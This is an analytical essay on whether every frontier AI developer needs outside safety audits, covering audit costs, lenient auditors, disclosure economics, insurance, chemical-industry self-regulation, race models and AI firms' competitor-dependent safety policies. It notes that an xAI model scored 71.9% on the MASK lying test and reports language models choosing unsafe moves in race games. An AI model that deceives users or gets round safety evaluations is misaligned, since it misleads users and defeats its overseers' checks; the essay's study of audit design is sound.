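The large firm pays $15 million that a large firm that refuses audits saves. The case for wide participation rests on this difference, which disappears if both firms accept audits. The small firm pays less in dollars but over 60 times as much relative to its revenue. Wide participation does not reduce that burden and extends it to more small firms. Exempting small firms would relieve them, but the large firms would then again have competitors that avoid the cost of an audit.

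Revenue is also an imperfect measure of a firm's size in this industry. A young developer may have billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales. An audit that looks unaffordable next to its revenue could cost a small fraction of what it spends on computing.

### Evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley

Financial regulation offers evidence on both asymmetries. The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the act requires managers of every listed company to assess the company's internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Larger companies must also pay an outside auditor to give an opinion on that assessment. In 2010 Congress exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from the auditor requirement, and in 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up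 to five years.

Some companies therefore undergo the extra check while others are exempt. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, studied companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reports that their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees rose by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies prepared early, and by $47,000 the year after. After adjusting for revenue, GAO found that companies subject to the check had audit fees 19% higher than exempt ones. It warns that its samples, of just under 100 companies, do not represent all listed companies.

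The gap in fees between companies with and without the check is modest, but fees are only part of the cost. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

The gap between small and large companies is much wider. An earlier GAO study of the act, reported by Fox News in about 2006, found that companies worth $75 million or less on the stock market paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, almost nine times the 13 cents paid by those worth over $1 billion. Internal costs grew slowly with company size in a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which GAO cites. They averaged between $1 million and $1.3 million at companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion, and around $1.8 million at those with more than $10 billion.

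Costs may have fallen as auditors and companies gained experience. One study that GAO reviewed estimated that fees rose by more than 50% when companies first came under the rule between 2004 and 2007, compared with the 13% GAO found for recent years. Experience cannot explain the whole difference, because the two samples differ and regulators dropped some audit procedures in 2007. Costs also do not always fall. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the demands of the body that oversees auditors, but officials there said the standard had not changed since 2007.

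The exemptions seem to have helped small companies. GAO cites research in which companies put the savings into research and development, and a study that found the exemption let managers spend less time with auditors.

The exemptions' effect on the reliability of accounts is less clear. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5% of small exempt companies made material corrections to their accounts each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that had the extra check. But the rate was 4% among the newly listed companies that Congress had also exempted, and 1.5% among the largest companies. Young firms may make more mistakes anyway, so their higher rate does not prove that the missing check was the cause.

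AI developers would probably pay more at first than the companies GAO studied. Those companies already had auditors for their accounts and were paying for an additional check, whereas a developer may be paying for its first safety audit of any kind. As in GAO's study, smaller companies should still pay a larger share of their revenue, because some of the work of understanding a company's systems is the same whatever the company earns.

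### Who pays the auditor

Companies normally pay for their own financial audits, and Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the two companies have other business to protect. There are still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Anthropic argues that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. When it announced the arrangement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

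A company that pays its auditor can usually also choose and replace it, so an auditor who reports a serious problem may lose next year's fee, and one known for leniency may attract clients. The company saves far more from a lenient audit than it could by bargaining over the fee.

Suppose an audit costs a company $15 million in fees, staff time and computing. A strict auditor also delays the release by two weeks, which costs $70 million, and creates legal and reputational risks with an expected cost of $25 million, for a total of $110 million. A lenient audit has the same direct cost but causes no delay and creates risks with an expected cost of $5 million, for a total of $20 million. Choosing the lenient auditor would save the company $90 million, six times the direct cost of the audit, so it could offer that auditor a higher fee and still come out well ahead. If customers and officials cannot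 tell the two audits apart, the company also gets the same credit for either one.

A strictly audited developer is at a disadvantage against firms that refuse audits and rivals with lenient auditors. Even if every firm accepted an audit, the disadvantage against rivals with lenient auditors would remain.

European car testing is a warning about auditors paid by the firms they check. *AI Audits* recounts that before the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, manufacturers paid the services that tested their cars in laboratories, and almost no one checked the cars independently on the road. Financial auditors, whose clients also pay them, have a mixed record of giving early warning. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had given 34% of these companies a bad opinion on their internal controls in time, but had approved the controls of the other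 66%. Some of the auditors who gave approval may have been lenient, while others may have done honest work and missed the problem, and it is impossible to tell which from the study's figures.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the developer it audits. METR took no money for its work on Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic supplied most of the information and could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Control over access and publication can make an audit lenient even without a fee. Brundage and colleagues therefore want new ways to pay auditors, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

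## Whether buyers, investors and insurers reward audited firms

An audit that costs $15 million does not put a developer at a disadvantage if it brings in $20 million of extra profit. The case for wide participation therefore depends on its third premise, that the market does not fully repay an audit's cost.

### Care that buyers cannot see

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can drive out good products when only the sellers know which ones are good, a process called adverse selection. In his example, used-car buyers who can't tell a sound car from a "lemon" will offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of sound cars then keep them, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers lower their offers again.

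When customers can't tell safe models from unsafe ones, AI developers can become less careful instead of leaving the market. Suppose customers would pay 100 for a model they knew was safe and 60 for one they knew was unsafe, safety work costs a developer 20, and half of the developers do it. Customers who can't tell the models apart pay 80 for any of them, which leaves a careful developer with 60 and a careless one with 80. If the careful developers stop doing safety work, customers pay 60 and every developer earns 60, although they could all have earned 80 by selling models that customers knew were safe.

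If an accurate audit costs 10, a careful developer that uses it to prove its model is safe earns 100 − 20 − 10 = 70, while a careless one earns 60. Adverse selection therefore explains why careful firms suffer when nobody can check their claims, but not why they would suffer after passing a credible audit.

### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, writing separately in 1981, concluded that when sellers can prove their quality, nearly all of them will, because buyers treat silence as bad news. Suppose developers' quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, audits are free and accurate, and buyers pay exactly the quality they expect. If no firm discloses its audit result, buyers pay every firm 50, so firms above 50 gain by disclosing. Buyers then know that the silent firms lie between 0 and 50 and pay them 25, so those above 25 disclose too. This process, which economists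 call unravelling, continues until nearly every firm has disclosed.

Lower-quality firms stay silent if disclosure costs money, as it does in the market Jovanovic (1982) studied in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*. Let an audit cost *c*, and let *t* be the quality of a firm that would earn the same with or without one. The quality of the silent firms is spread evenly from 0 to *t*, so buyers pay them the average, *t*/2. The firm at *t* would earn *t* − *c* by disclosing. Setting *t* − *c* equal to *t*/2 gives *t* = 2*c*, so a firm accepts an audit only if its quality is above 2*c*.

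| Cost of an audit | Firms that stay silent | Price a silent firm gets | What a firm of quality 90 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0 | 90 |
| 10 | Worst 20% | 10 | 80 |
| 25 | Worst 50% | 25 | 65 |
| 40 | Worst 80% | 40 | 50 |
| 50 | All | 50 | 50 |

In this model, every firm that accepts an audit earns more than the firms that stay silent. If the reward is too small, good firms go without an audit. An audit puts a careful firm at a disadvantage only if the firm accepts it for a reason other than the reward, such as principle, a legal duty or a wish to protect the industry. Weak market rewards may therefore mostly lead firms to skip audits, and less often cause audited firms to lose money.

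Audits can also be wasteful. When they cost 10, buyers still pay 50 per firm on average, just as they would if no firm could disclose, but four-fifths of the firms have each spent 10. The audits have moved money from worse firms to better ones, and firms as a group are poorer by the amount spent on audits. Jovanovic concluded that a free market produces more disclosure than is best for society, and found no support for making it mandatory. But he warned that this result seems to depend on special features of the model, in particular that sellers cannot misrepresent their quality. The example here also assumes that quality is fixed and that no one outside the market can get hurt, so it leaves out the benefit of an audit that leads a developer to repair a dangerous fault.

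Buyers punish silence less than the theory predicts. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) review research on disclosure, mainly in health care, education and finance, and report that unravelling often fails to happen. Unravelling requires buyers to notice that a firm has said nothing and to know that it could have proved its quality. As long as AI audits are rare, a buyer can't tell whether an unaudited developer has something to hide or has never been asked for an audit.

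### Safety that buyers do not pay for

Buyers in the example care about everything the audit measures. The AI audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the security of models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A company that uses a model to write software has good reason to pay for fewer bugs and protection of its own data, but much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop the model from helping a stranger attack a hospital.

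If buyers value only 30% of the quality that an audit measures, a firm of quality *q* can charge only 0.3*q* after proving it. An audit that costs 10 then attracts only firms with quality above about 67, so two-thirds of the industry goes unaudited, and no firm accepts an audit that costs 15 or more. If buyers valued all of the measured quality, only one-fifth of the industry would go unaudited at a cost of 10, and the limit would be 50. A developer that sells almost nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, gets almost no reward from customers for being audited.

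Buyers won't learn much about these risks from experience either. Dranove and Jin point out that customers often cannot trace a failure to a defect, and that experience helps little with things people rarely buy, such as open-heart surgery. A business could use an AI model for years without learning whether the model's safeguards would stop a terrorist. An audit could give buyers information they can't get any other way, but they might still be unwilling to pay for it.

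But the reward doesn't have to be large to cover a basic audit. If each extra dollar of sales brings 50 cents of profit, the developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue would recover the cost of a $15 million audit by selling $30 million more, an increase of less than 0.1%. A single large customer that insists on an audit could be enough. A strict audit that costs $110 million, including delay and legal risk, would require an increase of about 0.55%. The small developer with $200 million in revenue would need to raise sales by 5% to cover its $5 million audit.

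Small developers may also gain more from being audited. According to Dranove and Jin, good reviews are especially helpful to companies without a strong brand, and the conventional view is that praise in the magazine *Consumer Reports* was critical to Japanese carmakers' success in America in the 1970s. An audit might likewise help an unknown AI developer win customers who would have trusted a famous one without an audit. But those reviews helped drivers choose a good car for themselves, so they are weaker evidence that buyers would reward a company for protecting strangers.

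### What a model of the AI market predicts

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analysed a market in which one developer sells access to its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety. Each business then bargains over its fee, decides whether to add its own safety training, and competes for sales. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, cost the businesses money.

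Competition encourages these businesses to take care. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from rivals, so each generally spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. But competition also reduces the profits that pay for safety work, and in some cases total safety spending falls.

The developer may spend too little on safety because it shares the benefit with its business customers. Suppose an improvement costs the developer 6 and saves each of ten customers 1. If the developer can collect half of those savings through higher fees, it gets 5 and loses 1, even though the improvement saves 10 in total. The customers would be better off if they jointly made up the difference, but each bargains alone. Tsoy finds that a moderate minimum standard for the developer can raise the whole industry's profit, as long as the customers are also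 investing in safety. If the standard is too strict, the developer might leave the market.

Some of Tsoy's assumptions make market rewards more likely. The businesses bear the cost of accidents and know how much the developer has invested in safety, though real businesses might need an audit to learn this. Even so, they repay only part of the investment. This supports the third premise, but only in theory, because Tsoy did not test the model on data from real companies.

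Other assumptions also limit where the result applies. The main model has only one developer, so it cannot show whether customers would leave a careless developer for a careful one. Such switching might make the reward much larger. The model also assumes that the competing businesses are identical and that any standard is perfectly enforced, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. Its measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers from accidents.

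### Investors

Investors might reward an audited developer because they expect fewer accidents and lawsuits. They have used outside assessments at least since 1909, when John Moody began to rate bonds. The ratings have not always protected them. Dranove and Jin note that critics blamed the rating agencies for much of the financial crisis that began in 2007, because the agencies seemed to ignore system-wide risks while declaring individual firms sound.

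Investors also have limited reason to care about the worst accidents, because they can lose no more than they put in. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might be liable for. Suppose an accident would do $500 billion of damage and the developer is worth $100 billion. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5% saves the public an expected $2.5 billion a year but saves the owners only $0.5 billion. The owners would refuse to spend $1 billion a year on it, even though the public would gain more than that.

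Yet $0.5 billion is still much more than most audits would cost. Owners who believed these figures would pay $15 million for an audit that led to such a safeguard. Being judgment-proof is therefore a better explanation for rejecting very expensive safeguards than for refusing an audit. Overconfidence may be a more important reason for refusing one. Trout expects it to be common in a young industry with many start-ups, and owners who think an accident is almost impossible will see little value in an audit that makes it less likely.

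### What insurers can offer

Insurers have sometimes made outside checks worth paying for. Dranove and Jin recount that in 1894 American fire insurers set up a bureau that tested electrical devices for a fee. Makers of good devices could then stand out from inferior competitors. Many health insurers refuse to pay for treatment in unaccredited hospitals, which gives hospitals a strong reason to seek accreditation.

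Insurance can also make firms less careful, because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout asks when insurers do enough to outweigh it. They can charge risky clients more, inspect them, make them bear part of each loss, or refuse to cover them. But some insurers have charged too little to win business, and some have encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information.

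According to Trout, insurers improve safety least where customers and courts already punish carelessness, as they often do when a product harms its buyer. Insurers could help most with catastrophes that hurt people who are not customers, and frontier AI could cause such catastrophes. But Trout does not expect the market to provide this cover by itself, because insurers usually exclude catastrophic risks. Trout thinks a carefully designed legal mandate would be necessary. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and would probably benefit from a mandate, but Trout is also conceding that voluntary insurance will not solve the problem.

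Brundage and colleagues report that, at the start of 2026, some insurers were moving to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, while others had begun to sell special cover for it. They expect insurance to be most useful for the everyday risks of using AI systems, and less useful for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. If they are right, insurers will reward audits mainly for reducing losses that business customers already care about.

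Even where cover is available, a discount may not pay for the audit. If a developer buys $500 million of cover and an audit cuts the yearly chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%, the insurer's expected payout falls by $5 million. The insurer could afford to cut the premium by that amount, but this is only a third of the cost of a $15 million audit. The developer would have to buy $1.5 billion of cover for the discount to repay the full cost.

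Governments could also prefer audited suppliers when they buy software. Brundage and colleagues were still recommending such a rule in January 2026, especially for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. Private demand seems to be growing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with a certificate for AI agents and new tests every quarter. The service suggests that auditors expect businesses to pay for assurance about the agents they use. It is much weaker evidence on whether anyone will pay to have a developer's internal research examined.

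The third premise therefore looks weakest for basic audits of large developers that sell to businesses, since a tiny increase in sales would cover the cost. It looks strongest for deep audits of catastrophic risk and for developers with few customers.

### A badge that sheltered weaker firms

The American chemical industry shows what can happen when firms get credit for a label that nobody checks. Public opinion turned against the industry in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets for things like pollution and assessed their own progress, and at first no outsider had to verify the results.

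King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, weighted the emissions by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large companies and those with well-known names, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. The association had not expelled any company for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

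Members did not clean up faster than other companies. In one comparison they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies or plants. King and Lenox suggest that a label can be a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike, so a poor performer can join to escape pressure and then make less effort. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because those companies reported their emissions more fully.

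The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. The decline sped up after the programme began, but only among companies outside it. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. If so, the public treated non-membership as a bad sign, and membership shielded companies that deserved the same scrutiny.

Companies that struggle to reduce pollution may be the most eager to join, in which case the programme would not be the cause of their slow progress. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the two effects by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, which would also bring in a Dow plant in Louisiana that had faced no such pressure.

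The final version of their study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the gap equals nearly four years of cuts. The estimate depends on the assumption that cleaner methods at one plant do not make it much cheaper for the company to clean up its others.

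Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found more favourable results for membership when they looked at accidents. Preventing an accident also protects a company's own workers and equipment, so members may have had more reason to follow the safety codes than the pollution codes.

From 2005 the programme required members to get certified by an outside party. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared changes in accidents at members' and non-members' plants, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement, and it does not show whether certification reduced pollution. But it does not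 support the idea that adding an outside check to an existing programme reliably makes firms safer.

The chemical industry's reputation seems to have benefited from its programme anyway. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one company did less harm to the others after the programme began. Companies may have earned some of this trust by preventing accidents, but members also got credit on pollution, where they did no better than companies outside the programme.

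Responsible Care relied on self-assessment in the years the pollution studies cover, so it is poor evidence about rigorous audits. It more closely resembles audits that let the developer choose a lenient examiner. Desai, whose company sells AI assurance, complains that the White House accord does not define who may assess a developer or what independence requires, so customers might not know which assessments to trust.

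A last example shows how this affects careful developers. Half of all developers are careful and worth 80 to buyers, the other half are weak and worth 20, and an audit costs 10. A strict audit passes only the careful developers, which sell for 80 and keep 70. A lenient audit also passes half of the weak developers that try it. Two-thirds of the developers that pass are then careful, so buyers pay 60 for a developer with a pass and 20 for one without. A weak developer can expect to keep 30 if it tries the audit and 20 if it stays out, so every developer takes the audit. A careful developer then keeps 50, the same as it would have earned if audits did not exist.

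## How auditing every competitor discourages cutting corners

The fourth premise is that if some rivals escape audits, even an audited developer will be tempted to shorten or skip a safety test.

Auditing every competitor could reduce a firm's temptation to cut corners in two ways. The firm's own audit deters it by making it more likely to be caught. Audits of its rivals assure it that they aren't pulling ahead by skipping tests, so it has less to gain by skipping its own. Deterrence requires only the firm's own audit, but assurance requires an audit of every rival that could overtake it.

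### When the penalty outweighs the gain

A firm that cares only about profit will run a test if the chance of being caught skipping it, times the penalty, is greater than the gain from skipping. Suppose a firm would gain 20 by skipping a test, an auditor has a 50% chance of noticing, and the penalty is 50, counting lost customers as well as fines. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 50 = 25, which is more than 20, so the firm runs the test. But if an unaudited rival has taken the lead by skipping its own tests, the firm now loses more customers with each week of delay. If that raises the gain from skipping to 30, the same audit no longer deters the firm.

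| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | All rivals careful (gain 20) | Unaudited rival in the lead (gain 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | Skips the test | Skips the test |
| 50% | 25 | Runs the test | Skips the test |
| 70% | 35 | Runs the test | Runs the test |

The unaudited rival changes the firm's choice only in the middle row. An audit that catches little doesn't deter the firm from cutting corners even if every rival is audited, while one with a 70% chance of detection deters it even if a rival stays outside. For the firms inside a regime, stricter audits can therefore make up for some missing participants. Nobody knows the real figures for any AI developer, so it is unclear how often the middle row applies.

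Even if every firm accepts audits, the middle row has two stable outcomes. If each firm expects its rivals to be careful, each has a gain of 20 and runs the test. If each expects its rivals to skip tests and get away with it, each has a gain of 30 and skips too. For all of them to run the test, firms therefore have to believe their rivals' audits work.

Today's fines alone would rarely be large enough to deter companies from cutting corners. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. If a company loses $5 million for each day a release is late, as in the earlier example, skipping a three-day test saves it $15 million, so a $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

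Detecting a violation does little to discourage it unless a penalty follows. In August 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the threshold did not apply to coding models. The score is public, but Gallagher reports no penalty.

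### Why a rival's position matters

The rise in the gain from 20 to 30 is an assumption, but models of technological races give a reason for it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and nothing if there is a disaster. What it gets when a rival wins safely depends on how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

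Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and losing is as bad as a disaster. The leader would prefer to be more careful, but if it chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing just under 0.2. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, the highest level at which even a completely reckless follower can't overtake it, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

The 2013 model has no auditors, but one can add them by assuming that an audited team must choose a safety level of at least 0.5.

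| Team audited | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| Leader only | Follower | Just under 0.2 | Just over 80% |
| Follower only | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |
| Both | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |

Auditing only the leader is worse than auditing nobody, because it lets a more reckless team win the race. Auditing the follower lets the leader raise its own safety to 0.8 and still win, even if nobody audits the leader. This improvement comes from assuring the leader about its rival, without any deterrence. In this example, auditing the team close behind is most valuable, but a voluntary regime might well attract only the leader.

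The result depends on the leader having a small advantage and a strong dislike of losing. A leader ahead by 0.5 or more would meet the standard without an audit. If each team valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader could choose 0.6 without audits, because the follower would have no reason to take a large risk to overtake it.

Armstrong and colleagues found that having more teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know more about one another's abilities, since a team that knows it is close behind may take risks to catch up. This suggests that auditors should confirm that a company is careful without revealing how capable its unreleased models are.

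### When firms can respond to each other

Teams in the 2013 model choose once, but real companies can react to their rivals, as Askell and colleagues pointed out in their account of AI races. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own technology and shrinks as its rival's improves.

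Suppose both firms' profits grow at a yearly rate *a* when both advance at full speed, and safety research advances at a fraction *g* of that speed. Whenever technology is ahead of safety research, there is a constant yearly risk *h* of disaster. If the firms start level with safety research, they earn more by keeping pace with it than by racing when *h* is greater than (1 − *g*) × *a*. For example, if *a* is 10% and safety research advances at half speed, they earn more by keeping pace once the risk exceeds 5% a year.

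Even so, firms may race. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only stable outcome when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm that can hide an advance until deployment can build a lead before its rival responds. If the rival takes six months to respond and continues at half speed until then, the racing firm gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress. Openness about internal capabilities therefore helps in this model, though it can increase the danger in the 2013 model.

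The difference comes from what firms can do with the information. In a single contest, a team can use it only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that can respond quickly can use it to keep a rival from pulling ahead, which gives the rival less reason to speed up. The newer model probably fits an industry with frequent releases better, though the older one might fit better if companies thought the next AI system would decide the race.

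Audits would shorten the lag only if they were frequent and covered unreleased models. METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's automated research drew on extensive unpublished data, but its conclusions about risk concerned the models that existed on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. A rival deciding whether to slow down would need more recent information. The rival would also have to believe the risk of disaster was substantial, because a firm that thinks the risk is tiny will race even if it can see everything its competitors do.

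### When a standard covers only one party

A standard that binds only some firms can backfire even without a race. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a business that adapts it for a particular use. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety, then the business can add more, and the two share the revenue. In this model, a weak minimum standard for the business alone can make the final product less safe.

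Suppose the product earns 2 for each unit of safety, the two companies split the revenue equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 0.5 units of safety, for a total of 1, and makes a profit of 0.75.

A regulator now requires the business to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.9. Although the product already exceeds this level, the requirement means the developer can now add nothing and leave the business to meet the standard alone. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, the business's falls to 0.09, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.9. Also requiring the developer to add at least 0.5 would bring the safety level back to 1.

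This model describes a supplier and its customer, so it does not show that auditing one developer makes a rival less careful. It does suggest a danger in certifying businesses' AI agents without examining the developers of the underlying models. Laufer and colleagues also found that suitable standards for both parties can improve safety and make both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share. They have not tested either result on data from real companies.

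### Experiments with people and language models

The models assume that firms calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people actually behaved, analysing 338 participants who played a race in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After the fifth round and every later round, the race had a 20% chance of ending.

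The player in front won a prize, and tied players shared it. But a winner could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who lost the race always kept their earlier payments.

Even in the 90% group, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. The prize in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) is 100. If both players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, each gets 59. If one chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize but has a 10% chance of losing everything, for an expected total of about 99.

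Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' attitudes to risk, which were measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

The more interesting findings come from analyses that the researchers had not planned. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest version of the analysis. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But that effect was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The evidence that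 players copied a reckless opponent is therefore stronger than the evidence for the claim in the paper's title.

The game's results give some support to assurance, since players who saw a careful opponent tended to be more careful. They are less encouraging for deterrence, because raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90%, which resembles increasing a penalty, made no detectable difference. However, the game is only loosely comparable to auditing, because nobody inspected the players, only winners could suffer the penalty, and one player's recklessness could not cause an accident that hurt the other.

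In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, again including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the game with seven versions of language models and added races with three to five players. They gave the models 41 short comprehension tests and found that a model could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Giving the models correct arithmetic could change their later choices, and so could changing the labels for their answers.

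The models did not share a common strategy. Some chose Unsafe at similar overall rates but responded differently to their opponents or to falling behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, so the study does not confirm the 2013 prediction about larger races. The researchers describe their findings as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they tested. The study is better evidence that language models are unreliable stand-ins for companies than it is of how companies behave.

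### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Company policies offer more direct evidence, because several developers have written that their safeguards may depend on what other developers do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined these statements in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for GovAI, a research centre in London. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

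OpenAI's clause, among the most detailed, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote that its recommended security levels would have limited social value unless the whole field applied them.

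The reasoning is that one company's strong safeguards do little if a rival's model has weak ones. Williams and colleagues accept that this can be true but doubt that companies can tell when it is. A company would have to assess a rival's capabilities and safeguards, then the effect of relaxing its own safeguards, and much of the necessary information is secret. A criminal may also not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may get more help from two models than from one. Accidents such as bad medical advice are likely to increase with the number of people using a risky model, whatever other models are available.

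Small increases in risk can also compound. If six companies in turn each accept a risk 10% higher than the one before, the last accepts a risk 77% higher than the starting level. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would limit how far it lowered its own standard, but a single reckless company could still lead everyone else to lower theirs.

Auditing every competitor could keep a firm from relaxing its safeguards in the mistaken belief that a rival's are weak. But an audit could also confirm that a rival's safeguards are weak, which OpenAI would need to establish before relaxing its own. Unless the rival then has to improve, other firms could lower their safeguards to match.

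### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic's policy has become more dependent on its rivals over time. The first version, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in response to another developer only in an extreme emergency. Williams and colleagues found a broader clause from October 2024, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, according to Gallagher, Anthropic dropped its central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

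The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. The company says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations alone.

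An appendix describes when it would delay for safety:

- **If Anthropic is in the lead.** It has developed or will soon develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **If competitors have strong safeguards.** It has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to having one, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. It will delay until it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction.

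Neither commitment applies if a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. One unaudited rival could therefore be enough to release Anthropic from a promise to delay, even if every other developer had passed a rigorous audit. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so in other cases.

These conditions may soon matter. The policy links the term "highly capable" to a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain of this.

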